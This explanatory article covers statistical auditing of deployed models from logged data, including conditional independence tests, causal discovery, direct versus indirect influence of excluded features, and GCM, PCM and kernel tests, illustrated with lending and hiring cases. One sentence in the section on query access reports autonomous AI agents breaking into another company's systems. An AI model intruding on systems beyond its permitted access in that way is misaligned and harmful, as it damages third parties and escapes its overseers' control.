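# Testing from logged data whether a deployed model uses features it should ignore: conditional independence tests and causal discovery

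## What it means for a model to use a feature it should ignore

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use machine-learning models that must ignore certain facts about a case, such as an applicant's sex or the mark that a hospital leaves on its X-rays. Such a fact is the excluded feature, and whatever the model returns for a case (a score, rank, label or text) is its output. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ignores the excluded feature often has only logged data, which are records of cases and outputs from normal use, without any intervention by the auditor. Two families of statistical methods work on such records. Conditional independence tests check whether the excluded feature helps predict the output once the auditor knows other facts about the case. Causal discovery algorithms usually run many of these tests and combine the results into a diagram of which variables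 affect which. Both must account for the fact that outputs can differ between groups even when the model does not use group membership.

Take a lender whose model must ignore group membership, A. Half the applicants belong to group 0 and half to group 1. In group 0, 60% have a high income; in group 1, 40% do. The model approves 80% of high-income applicants and 20% of the others, and whatever separates approvals from refusals at a given income has nothing to do with the group. With 1,000 applicants the log looks like this:

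| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 240 of 300 approved (80%) | 160 of 200 approved (80%) |
| Other income | 40 of 200 approved (20%) | 60 of 300 approved (20%) |
| All applicants | 280 of 500 approved (56%) | 220 of 500 approved (44%) |

Overall, an applicant's group helps to predict the decision, but it adds nothing once the applicant's income is known. The overall gap between groups could still count as adverse impact under US guidance on employment discrimination, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies to real hiring models. The guidance compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group. A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. Here the ratio is 44/56, or 0.79.

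### Influence and correlation

Direct influence means that changing the excluded feature while every other input stays fixed changes the output. An engineer at the lender could test for it by changing only A in an application and running the model again. For this model, the output would never change.

An excluded feature has indirect influence when it affects the output only through other inputs. Suppose employers pay members of group 1 less because of their group. Their lower income makes approval less likely, so A causes the 12-point gap even though the model responds only to income. Income is a legitimate feature, which means the model may use it. It is also a proxy, an allowed input that carries information about the excluded feature, because a high-income applicant belongs to group 0 with probability 60% instead of 50%.

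Now suppose that employers pay both groups alike, and that the region where people grew up affects both their earnings and their group, as it might if the groups were religious denominations. Group membership, A, still correlates with approval but has no effect on anything. If the lender's log omits region, then region is a hidden common cause, an unrecorded variable that affects two recorded ones and so makes them correlate.

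The table is the same in both stories, so it cannot show which of them is true. It can help answer the narrower question of whether the model treats applicants with the same legitimate features differently by group. Whether a ban on using A should also cover A's indirect influence is a legal and moral question that the table cannot settle.

### Three kinds of exclusion

How the lender, or anyone else, goes about excluding a feature changes what "using it" can mean.

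The simplest way to keep a model from using a feature is to leave it out of the inputs. The feature then can't have a direct influence in the strict sense, because there is no input value to change. Anything the model picks up about the group must come through proxies, though that can be a lot. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, fitted credit-scoring models to 20,000 applications at a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression without any sensitive attributes still gave the disadvantaged subgroup a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, and a neural network, which predicted defaults more accurately, widened the disparity to 0.58. The network may have inferred group membership from other inputs, or it may only have picked up real differences in credit risk more finely, and the ratio is consistent with both explanations.

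Alternatively, the feature stays among the inputs and the developer tells or trains the model to disregard it. A language model may receive a whole application, including the applicant's sex, with an instruction not to consider sex. A developer can also add a penalty during training. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers that took a sensitive attribute as one of five inputs, and for some of them added a penalty that grew with the gap between the two groups' average predictions. Such a penalty can shrink the gap without making the model ignore the attribute. For example, the lender's model might, under such a penalty, approve 74% of high-income applicants and 14% of other applicants in group 0, and 86% and 26% in group 1. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%, because the model would be using A to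 approve applicants in group 1 more often at each income level.

In the remaining kind of exclusion, the feature is embedded in raw text or an image. In job applications, names like Jamal and hobbies like softball can indicate race and gender, two examples that Bommasani and colleagues cite from earlier research. An X-ray classifier takes in thousands of pixels, and a hospital's mark on the image is not a separate input. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) relates the output, which is computed from the pixels, to a short list of features that people can recognise and annotate, such as fluid around the lung or the colour of a bird's wing. Direct influence then means that altering the mark, while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, alters the output. To test for this in a log, someone must first have recorded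 which pictures have the mark.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph for the story of unequal pay is A → H → Y, and the graph for the story of the regions is A ← R → H → Y, where H is income, R is region and Y is the lender's decision. Either graph would have an arrow straight from A to Y only if the model itself used A.

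Arrows in a causal graph represent claims about interventions. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) says that X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to some value instead of another changes the distribution of Y. The notation do(X = x) means that X is set to x from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. Observing X = x only selects the cases where X happened to have that value. In the paper's example, two genes correlate equally strongly with a trait, but only one causes it. Switching off that gene reduces the trait, while switching off the other, which only shares a common cause with the trait, has no effect on it.

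The lender example has the same split. Among logged applicants with A = 1, approval is 44% in both causal stories, but the stories give different results when do(A = 1) is applied to everyone. If group membership determines pay, everyone's income shifts to group 1's level and approval is 44%. If region explains the link between group and pay, incomes stay half high and half low, and approval is 50%. Setting a person's group is an odd intervention to imagine. Direct influence involves an easier one, which changes A on the application instead of changing the applicant, and it has no effect on approval in either story.

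Logged data contain no interventions, but the shape of a graph does leave traces in them. The trace to look for is conditional independence: once a third set of variables is known, neither of two variables tells anything more about the other. For the lender, this means that

P(Y = 1 | A, H) = P(Y = 1 | H)

for both groups at both income levels, which statisticians abbreviate to Y ⊥ A | H. The table satisfies it, with 80% matching 80% and 20% matching 20%.

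In the chain A → H → Y, A and Y are correlated but become independent once H is known. In a fork, one cause has two effects. For example, if one hospital stamps its X-rays and also receives the sickest patients, the graph is stamp ← hospital → pneumonia. The stamp is correlated with pneumonia across all X-rays, but within any single hospital it gives no information about the patient.

A collider is the reverse of a fork: a variable with two arrows pointing into it. Knowing its value creates dependence between its causes, whereas knowing the common cause in a fork removes the dependence between its effects. For example, a bank might pass an application to a human officer if the income is low or the paperwork is incomplete. Even if these two problems are unrelated among all applicants, they are strongly related among the officer's files, because any file with complete paperwork must have a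 low income. An auditor who receives only those files, or who holds too many variables fixed, can therefore find a correlation between two things that have no influence on each other and no common cause.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains why conditional independence tests cannot tell chains from forks. X → Z → Y, X ← Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, and they imply no other independence. A collider implies a different pattern of independence, and causal discovery gets many of its arrowheads from colliders. In an audit, we also know that the contents of an X-ray may affect the classifier's output but the output cannot affect the contents. Sani and colleagues build this knowledge into their method.

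Relating a causal graph to data requires assumptions. One is the Markov condition, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable it does not affect, directly or indirectly. If income is the decision's only direct cause in the graph, this condition implies Y ⊥ A | H. A log that violates this independence is therefore evidence against the graph. Concluding that the model uses A requires further conditions, including that the auditor has recorded the right legitimate features.

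To infer a causal graph from data, an auditor needs to assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from coincidence or cancellation. Averin and colleagues give a linear example in which X raises Y by α per unit, Y raises Z by β, and X also acts on Z directly by −αβ. The two effects of X on Z sum to zero, so X and Z look unrelated. Training a model to reduce a gap between groups pushes it toward this kind of cancellation. It happens to the lender under the fairness penalty if group membership affects pay, because lower incomes reduce Y for group 1, favourable treatment raises it, and A and Y end up independent overall.

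Finally, positivity is the assumption that every combination of feature values can occur in the data. If nobody in group 1 had a high income, the top right cell of the lender's table would be empty, and no test could compare the groups at high incomes.

### Deciding from a finite log

The table above is neater than real data would be. A real log is a sample, so even a model that ignores A will show small gaps at equal income by chance. A test therefore starts from a null hypothesis, the claim the auditor tries to refute. In an audit, this is usually that the output is independent of the excluded feature given the legitimate ones. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed. Auditors commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

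The cruder null hypothesis for the lender is that both groups have the same overall chance of approval. With 500 applicants in each group, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about 3.2 percentage points. The actual difference of 12 points is 3.8 times that, and the p-value is roughly 0.00015. The overall correlation is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't show whether the model uses group membership. The relevant test for that is of the conditional null hypothesis, and the conditional gaps in the table are zero.

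A test can find dependence where there is none or miss dependence that exists. The rate of the first error is called the false alarm rate, or Type I error rate, and it is 5% for a test that works as intended at the 0.05 threshold. Power is how often a test detects dependence that exists, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose that the lender's model did discriminate, approving 72% of high-income applicants from group 1 instead of 80%. With the 300 and 200 high-income applicants in the table, a standard comparison of two proportions would detect this only a little more than half the time. With ten times the records, it would almost always detect it. A test that finds no dependence is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature until someone has calculated how large an effect the test could have detected.

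### Logs without query access

An auditor with query access, who can send the model any input and see the output, would not need much of this. Such an auditor could change A on the application form and see whether the output changes. But companies have reasons to refuse query access. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and the privacy of the people in the data, and note that outsiders can use queries alone to reconstruct properties of a model, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation. A company may refuse even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved.

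*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) distinguishes between auditors who get aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, and individual records without them. The tests discussed here need individual records with outputs, and with the relevant columns in the same table. Journalists in Sweden could not get this for a model that picked benefit claimants for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the country's Social Insurance Agency refused to disclose the model's code or inputs, so the journalists obtained 6,129 records from a supervisory body. The model selected women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and people with below-median incomes almost three times as often as those above the median. But the records came in five separate versions, one per characteristic, which nobody could merge, so the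 journalists could not compare women with men at the same income. The agency has since suspended the model, after the data protection authority began to look into it in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses richer logs, covering 1.5 million trips, which 258 British Uber drivers obtained through their legal right to copies of their own data. The researchers had no access to the pricing system. Counting time spent waiting for jobs, average hourly pay after inflation fell from £22.20 in the year before Uber introduced dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. The researchers do not attribute the fall to the new algorithm, since passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed too.

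Bommasani and colleagues also worked from a log in their hiring study, the first to observe one vendor's deployed algorithms across many employers. They analysed 4.2 million applications that the vendor, pymetrics, had scored with models based on online games. The researchers had the applicants' gameplay features and scores, and they asked pymetrics to run other employers' models on 1,000 sampled applicants to see how they would have fared. The games do not openly record race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Over all positions together, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is within the guidance. But of the individual positions with enough data, 17.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, or 10.6% after correcting for the false alarms expected from hundreds of tests. Looking at each position separately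 therefore revealed gaps, whereas holding a third variable fixed made the gap vanish in the example of the imaginary lender. We cannot tell from the ratios whether the models had in effect reconstructed race from the way people played or whether the groups differed in ways that the employers could legitimately care about. Stanford University (2026) reported that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased.

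## When dependence in logged data proves that the model uses the feature

Correlation is usually poor evidence of causation because the supposed effect may be the cause, or something unrecorded may affect both. Both problems can be ruled out for a model whose inputs are all logged. A lender's model, for example, computes its output after it receives the application, so the output cannot have affected the application. The model also responds only to its inputs, so anything else can affect the output only through logged inputs, which the auditor can hold fixed. In *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, Chen and Bhatia (2025) build on these two facts to prove that in this favourable case logged data can identify exactly which features a model uses, without any experiment on the model.

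### The predictive graph

The causal graph of a model can differ greatly from the causal graph of the things it describes. In Chen and Bhatia's example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from the patient's age, disease and prescription. Changing a real patient's prescription has no effect on the symptom, so a conventional graph has no arrow from prescription to symptom. But changing the prescription in the model's input may well change the predicted symptom, and if it does, the model's graph needs that arrow.

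*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the two graphs by giving each feature two variables: its true value in the world and the value that enters the algorithm. The true values may affect one another in any way. To study the algorithm, we only need to know that the entered values cause the output.

Chen and Bhatia define a predictive graph as a causal graph over a set of features and an output Y, in which the only possible link between a feature and Y is an arrow from the feature to Y. This means that Y affects no feature and shares no hidden common cause with one. Features may affect one another and may share hidden common causes, as group and income do among the lender's applicants if region shapes both. The output may be partly random, as when a language model samples its words, as long as the randomness is independent of the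 features.

### Proposition 6 and its proof

Let X be the feature under test and Z all the other features together. X is a direct cause of Y if, for some values x and z,

P(Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

On the left, someone sets every feature. On the right, someone sets all but X, which takes the value it would have taken anyway. If the two sides differ, X directly influences the output.

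Chen and Bhatia prove (Proposition 6) that, in a predictive graph where positivity holds, X is a direct cause of Y exactly when Y depends on X given Z. The proof has four steps.

1. Setting all the features gives the same distribution of outputs as observing them: P(y | do(x), do(z)) = P(y | x, z). Once every input has a fixed value, only the model's own randomness remains, and it is the same whether someone chose the inputs or they arose naturally. Positivity ensures that cases with these values occur, so the right-hand side is defined.
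2. If someone sets Z and leaves X alone, the probability of an output y is a weighted average over the values of X: P(y | do(z)) = Σₓ P(y | x, z) P(x | do(z)).
3. Suppose that Y is independent of X given Z. Then P(y | x, z) is the same for every x, and so is equal to its own average. Setting X as well changes nothing, so X is not a direct cause.
4. Suppose instead that Y depends on X given Z. Then for some y and z, the probabilities P(y | x, z) differ between values of X. The highest of them lies above the average, because positivity gives every value of X some weight. Setting X to the value with the highest probability therefore changes the distribution of Y, and X is a direct cause.

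After training with the fairness penalty, the lender's model approved 74% of high-income applicants in group 0 and 86% in group 1. Half of all applicants are in each group, so setting every applicant's income to high while leaving group unchanged would give an approval rate of 80%. Setting everyone's group to 1 as well would raise the rate to 86%, so group (A) is a direct cause. The evidence for this in the log is the gap between 74% and 86%.

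The model's equal overall approval rates violate faithfulness, but the proof does not assume it. Once income is fixed, only the model's own response to A can produce a gap in approval rates.

Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, reach a parallel result outside auditing, for problems such as finding the genes that directly cause a trait. The trait cannot affect the genes, just as an output cannot affect its inputs. They test each variable against all the others and do not need faithfulness either, though they assume that direct effects on the outcome are linear. For variable j, the quantity they test is

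χⱼ = E[(Y − E(Y | X₋ⱼ)) (Xⱼ − E(Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ))],

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other variables. Each factor is the part of a variable that the others fail to predict. If Xⱼ has a direct effect of size θⱼ, then χⱼ is θⱼ times the average square of the second factor, and if it has none, χⱼ is zero. The method fails for a variable that the others predict perfectly, since the second factor is then always zero. This is the linear counterpart of a failure of positivity. In genetics, the absence of a hidden common cause of gene and trait is an assumption about nature. For a model, an auditor can check it by comparing the log with a list of the model's inputs.

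Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, had already explained models by estimating each input's causal effect from observed inputs and outputs. They test whether an input's average effect is zero, a weaker requirement than conditional independence. Suppose the lender's model raised group 1's chances by ten percentage points at high incomes and lowered them by ten at other incomes. Half of all applicants have high incomes, so the average effect of A would be zero, although A would affect every decision. A test based on Proposition 6 compares the groups at each income level and could find both gaps.

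Holding every other feature fixed requires a lot of data. Chen and Bhatia point out that with 100 yes-or-no features to hold fixed, an auditor needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ records to see each combination once. They also offer search algorithms that hold fewer features fixed but require further assumptions. Positivity fails outright when one input duplicates another, as often happens in real models.

### What a verdict means for each kind of exclusion

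Proposition 6 applies most directly when the excluded feature is one of the inputs and the developer has trained the model to ignore it. If the log contains all the other inputs and positivity holds, a rejection is evidence of direct influence, and the only other explanation is a false alarm. A pass means that any direct influence is too small, or confined to too few cases, for the test to detect.

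If the developer has left the feature A out of the inputs, and the log contains every input, the output must be independent of A given those inputs. The output is some function f(Z, U), where Z is now the full set of inputs and U is randomness unrelated to the applicants. Once Z is known, only U can vary, and U carries no information about A. The test therefore checks the company's description of the system, and a rejection, unless it is a false alarm, reveals an undeclared input. The model may receive a field that nobody listed, or an employee who has met the applicants may be overriding some of its decisions. The lender may also have replaced the model halfway through the log, just as the mix of applicants changed. The model version then acts as an input, and an auditor who doesn't know about the switch will find a dependence on group that neither version has.

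In this situation, a model can pass the test even if it relies on a proxy. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, imagine a loan model that is forbidden to use race but allowed to use hair colour. In their example, hair colour has no effect on repayment and correlates with it only because race affects both, so a model that relies on hair colour is using a noisy version of race. If the model decides on hair colour alone, race doesn't help predict its output among applicants with the same hair colour, so the model passes.

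To catch this model, the auditor must hold fixed only the features that a lender has good reason to use, such as credit rating, and leave out hair colour. Race and the output will then be dependent. But rejecting independence now shows only that something outside the auditor's list carries information about race and affects the output, and no longer that race has a direct influence.

A change in US lending law has made direct use more important relative to unequal effects. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from its regulation on equal credit opportunity, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule states that the statute behind the regulation does not recognise liability for disparate impact. NCLC, a US consumer-law organisation, reports that the rule took effect on 21 July. It explains that disparate-impact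 liability covers practices that are neutral on their face but harm people in a protected class. A gap that arises entirely through income would be an example.

When the excluded feature is embedded in an image or text, a test that holds the whole input fixed cannot detect whether the model uses the feature. For example, X-rays with identical pixels either all have a hospital's mark or all lack it, so the classifier's output is independent of the mark given the pixels, even if the classifier uses only the mark. The same problem arises when a language model must ignore an applicant's sex, because the words that reveal it are part of the input.

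An auditor of an image or text model can hold fixed only a short list of annotated features, so everything else in the picture or text is an unrecorded input. Sani and colleagues therefore allow hidden common causes between the annotated features and the output of an image classifier, rather than assuming a predictive graph. Their causal discovery method separates possible causes of the output from features that may only be correlated with it.

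### What one missing input does

Suppose now that the lender's log leaves out one input. The applicants' incomes are as before. Let W be whether an applicant has savings. At every income level, 70% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 have savings, but W does not appear in the log. Consider two models that the lender might be running, where H is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise:

- Model one approves with probability 0.2 + 0.3H + 0.3W.
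- Model two approves with probability 0.29 + 0.3H + 0.12(1 − A).

Model one ignores group membership, while model two ignores savings and adds 12 percentage points to every group 0 applicant's chance of approval. An auditor whose data lack W sees model one's approval rates averaged over people with and without savings. The savings term adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the rate for group 0 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the rate for group 1.

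| Applicants | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, high income | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.21 = 0.71 | 0.29 + 0.3 + 0.12 = 0.71 |
| Group 1, high income | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.59 | 0.29 + 0.3 = 0.59 |
| Group 0, other income | 0.2 + 0.21 = 0.41 | 0.29 + 0.12 = 0.41 |
| Group 1, other income | 0.2 + 0.09 = 0.29 | 0.29 |

No test on A, H and the output can separate these models, because every possible log has the same probability under both. A test that correctly flags model two as using A will therefore wrongly flag model one just as often. With the lender's 1,000 applicants, a standard test that combines the gaps at the two income levels would reject independence about 97% of the time for either model. More records would only bring both rates closer to 100%.

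Model one does not contradict Proposition 6, because A, H and the output do not form a predictive graph. If region affects both group and savings, it is a hidden common cause of A and the output. If group membership affects savings, A influences the output indirectly through savings, which the auditor can't see. Changing A on the application form would not change model one's decision in either case.

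Adding the missing column would show which model uses group membership. Among high-income applicants with savings, model one approves 80% of both groups, while model two still approves 71% of group 0 and 59% of group 1.

A missing input can also hide direct influence. A third model approves with probability 0.2 + 0.3H + 0.3W + 0.12A. The extra 12 percentage points for group 1 exactly offset that group's lower savings, so both groups have approval rates of 71% at high incomes and 41% at other incomes. The auditor finds that approval is independent of A given income, although the model uses A in every decision. A developer who trained the model to close the gap at each income level could easily produce this result. Such cancellations can't hide direct influence when the log contains every input, but when one is missing, trusting a pass again requires assuming faithfulness.

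The auditor may still be able to limit what a missing input could explain. At a given income, a yes-or-no input creates a gap equal to its effect on the probability of approval multiplied by the difference in how common it is in the two groups. In model one this is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. An effect on a probability can't exceed 1, so a missing yes-or-no input whose frequency differs between the groups by less than 12 percentage points could not produce the whole gap. If the auditor can establish from other data that no plausible input differs that much, a gap of 12 points is evidence of direct influence. Several missing inputs need the same scrutiny as a single one, because small differences in each can add up.

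Inputs can also be missing even when the log seems to have a column for them. If the model reads exact income but the log records only "high" or "other", the variation within each band is an unrecorded input. High earners in group 0 may earn more than high earners in group 1, which would create a gap between the groups' outputs at the same recorded income. A similar problem arises if the log holds applicants' true details but the model received some that a clerk had mistyped.

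A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the auditor can check whether the log is complete. If two cases match on every logged input but have different outputs, the log is missing an input, though the auditor can't tell from the mismatch whether that input is related to the excluded feature.

### How complete real logs are

Some lenders must keep a log close to the one Proposition 6 requires. CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires US lenders to keep the recorded information they used to evaluate an application, for 25 months in most cases and for shorter periods in business lending. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12*, which gives the official interpretation, says that a lender whose system decides mechanically can comply by keeping "the information actually entered". But the excluded feature may be missing from the log, because lenders are allowed to keep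 information they are forbidden to use only if they obtained it in certain ways, such as from a credit bureau without asking for it or under a duty to monitor compliance.

European law will require less. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require many high-risk systems to log events automatically, in enough detail to trace how the systems function. The article explicitly requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, and only when a search produces a match.

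A hiring audit in Barcelona had far less information than a mechanical lender's files provide. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 records from the city's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. For jobs with mid-range salaries, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men. The records omit candidates' qualifications, skills and work experience, and 24% of them lack gender. Staff can filter by gender on the platform, but nobody documents the keywords they choose or the reasons for their final selections. The gap might therefore come from a filter, from staff judgement or from differences in experience. The agency also doesn't record which candidates a search left out, so an auditor cannot compare them with those the platform returned.

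Missing inputs also complicate the best-known dispute about a risk score, which concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica ran a regression on data from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being African-American led to a higher score, after controlling for criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that the regression assumed a linear effect of age, which they believe is wrong. They also object to any attempt to explain the scores by regression on ProPublica's data, because so many inputs are missing. Of the 137 questionnaire items that COMPAS draws on, they lacked all 12 on education and work and all 10 on substance abuse, even after adding probation records. If a recorded feature correlates with the missing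 answers, a regression attributes part of their effect to that feature.

Rudin and colleagues tried to work around the gap by using the lowest score at each age. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate contributions from age and from its other inputs, and that at most ages at least one defendant had the least risky answers to everything else. Under these assumptions, the lowest scores depend only on age. They formed a bent line, although the developer's documentation describes a straight one. After subtracting this age component, the researchers found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. This weakens ProPublica's conclusion but does not establish the opposite one, because only the developer can check the assumptions about the formula.

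## How nonlinear conditional independence tests work

One objection to ProPublica's regression was that it assumed age had a linear effect. A trained model's output rarely depends linearly on its inputs, so an auditor needs a test that can remove the influence of the legitimate features whatever form it takes. All the tests below use the same records, which contain three things for each case: the excluded feature A, the output Y, and the conditioning features Z, which the auditor holds fixed. The null hypothesis is again Y ⊥ A | Z.

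### Why partial correlation fails

The classic test predicts A from Z with a straight line, predicts Y from Z with another, and correlates the prediction errors, or residuals. The result ρ is the partial correlation. Fisher's z-test compares

√(n − |Z| − 3) · ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

with a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of records and |Z| the number of conditioning features. If A, Y and Z jointly follow a normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. Outside that case the test can go wrong in both directions.

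Suppose a car insurer's model charges drivers more the further their age is from the average, and must ignore how many hours a week they work. Young and old drivers tend to work less. Let Z be age, rescaled to a standard normal distribution. Leaving units aside, let the premium be Y = Z² and working time be A = −Z² plus noise with the same variance as Z². The best straight-line fit of Z² against Z is flat, so the linear regressions remove none of age's effect, and the partial correlation between Y and A is −0.71. With 100 drivers, Fisher's statistic has an absolute value of 8.6 and the p-value is practically zero, even though the model ignores A.

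*The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (Lundborg, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the opposite error. A, Z and a noise term are independent standard normal variables, and Y is A² plus the noise. Large positive and large negative values of A both raise Y, so the correlation between A and Y is zero even though A is the only feature that affects Y.

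### Residual covariance

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, keep the idea of comparing residuals but let the auditor replace the straight lines with any regression method, such as a random forest. Their generalised covariance measure (GCM) takes five steps:

1. Predict A from Z. If A is a yes-or-no feature, the prediction is a probability.
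2. Predict Y from Z, without using A.
3. For each record, multiply the two residuals: Rᵢ = (Aᵢ − predicted Aᵢ)(Yᵢ − predicted Yᵢ).
4. Compute T = √n · R̄ / s, where R̄ is the mean of the products and s is their standard deviation.
5. Compare the size of T with a standard normal distribution to get the p-value.

With n = 100, a mean product of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.4, T is 10 × 0.08 / 0.4 = 2.0. A standard normal variable is at least 2 away from zero with probability 0.046, so the auditor would reject independence at the 0.05 threshold.

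In the earlier lender example, the products average to zero if the model ignores A. Among high-income applicants, 40% belong to group 1 and the model approves 80%. A group 1 applicant therefore has a residual of 0.6 for A. If the model approves the applicant, the residual for Y is 0.2 and the product is 0.12. If it refuses, the residual is −0.8 and the product is −0.48. Because the model ignores A, it approves 80% of the group 1 applicants too, so their average product is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.48 = 0. If it approved high-income applicants in group 1 more often than those in group 0, the average would be positive.

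Unlike GCM, partial correlation divides by the standard deviations of the two sets of residuals separately. Shah and Peters show why this matters with an example in which A = Z·N₁ and Y = Z·N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. A and Y are independent given Z, which affects their spread but not their averages. The products of residuals have a variance of 3, but the product of the two residual variances is 1, so the standard deviation of the partial-correlation statistic is √3 times what it should be. A test at the 0.05 threshold would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time. GCM avoids this error by using the variance of the products themselves.

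The regressions need only moderate accuracy. Each residual is the true residual plus a prediction error, so the average product of the residuals contains a term that multiplies the two regressions' errors, and this term is far smaller than either error when both are small. Shah and Peters prove that, under mild further conditions, T follows a standard normal distribution in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The product shrinks fast enough if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, and a very accurate regression can make up for a poorer one. Auditors can also compare regression methods by how well they predict, which is easier than judging assumptions about the joint distribution of all the variables.

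If an excluded feature such as religion has many categories, the auditor can compute one T per category and take the largest in absolute value. The auditor can then estimate how large this maximum tends to be by chance by simulating draws from a multivariate normal distribution, with correlations estimated from the log.

GCM estimates the covariance between A and Y given Z, averaged over Z, so it cannot detect dependence that averages to zero. The earlier lending model, for example, favoured group 1 by ten percentage points at high incomes and group 0 by ten at other incomes. The mean product of residuals is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024 at high incomes and −0.024 at other incomes. These cancel, so GCM has no power, no matter how long the log is.

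### Weights and projections

Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021), in *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, multiply each Rᵢ by a weight that depends on Zᵢ before averaging. With a weight of +1 at high incomes and −1 at other incomes, the lender's weighted products average 0.024 instead of zero, so the test will detect the dependence if the log is long enough.

An auditor rarely knows the right weights in advance. One method tries several fixed weight functions and combines the results. A second method estimates the weights from part of the log. It regresses the products of residuals on Z and uses the sign of the predicted product as the weight for each value of Z. It then runs the test on the remaining records, because choosing weights on the same records used for the test would turn chance fluctuations into apparent dependence.

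In simulations with 200 records, Scheidegger and colleagues varied the effect of A on Y from linear to quadratic. The plain test had more power when the effect was nearly linear. When the effect was quadratic, the plain test rejected no more often than it would by chance, while both weighted methods still had considerable power. If A and Y are both yes-or-no variables, the method with estimated weights can detect any form of dependence, given enough data and accurate regressions.

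For numerical variables, weights can still fail. In the example where Y is A² plus noise, the covariance between A and Y is zero at every value of Z, so reweighting the values of Z does not help. Lundborg and colleagues therefore transform A itself. Their projected covariance measure (PCM) uses one half of the log to learn what A adds to the prediction of the output and the other half to test it:

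1. In the first half, predict Y from A and Z together. Regress these predictions on Z alone and subtract the result, which leaves an estimate of E(Y | A, Z) − E(Y | Z), the contribution of A.
2. Divide this contribution by an estimate of the variance of Y given A and Z, so that cases with noisy outputs count for less. Call the resulting function f.
3. In the second half, regress f on Z and Y on Z, and multiply the two sets of residuals.
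4. Compute T as in GCM, and reject independence if T exceeds 1.645.

The threshold is one-sided because f is higher where A appeared to raise the output. If A has an effect, f should correlate positively with the part of the output that Z does not explain. In the quadratic example, A contributes A² − 1, and the mean product of residuals is 2. With perfect regressions and 100 records in the second half, T would be around 2.6.

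Different random splits of the log can lead to different verdicts, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several splits.

PCM tests whether A changes the average output given Z. For a yes-or-no output, this is the same as testing conditional independence, but for a numerical output it is narrower. Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant in group 0 a credit limit of £5,000, and gives each applicant in group 1 either £2,000 or £8,000 with equal probability. Both groups average £5,000, so neither PCM nor GCM, weighted or unweighted, can detect the difference. An auditor who suspected such a pattern could instead test a yes-or-no version of the output, such as whether the limit exceeds £6,000.

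### The kernel test

The kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI) compares whole distributions instead of averages. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Peters and colleagues, 2012) introduced the test, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) restates it in a form that makes each part easier to see.

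A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With a lengthscale of £5,000, two incomes £1,000 apart have a similarity of 0.98, and two incomes £10,000 apart have a similarity of 0.14. An auditor can also define kernels for text or images.

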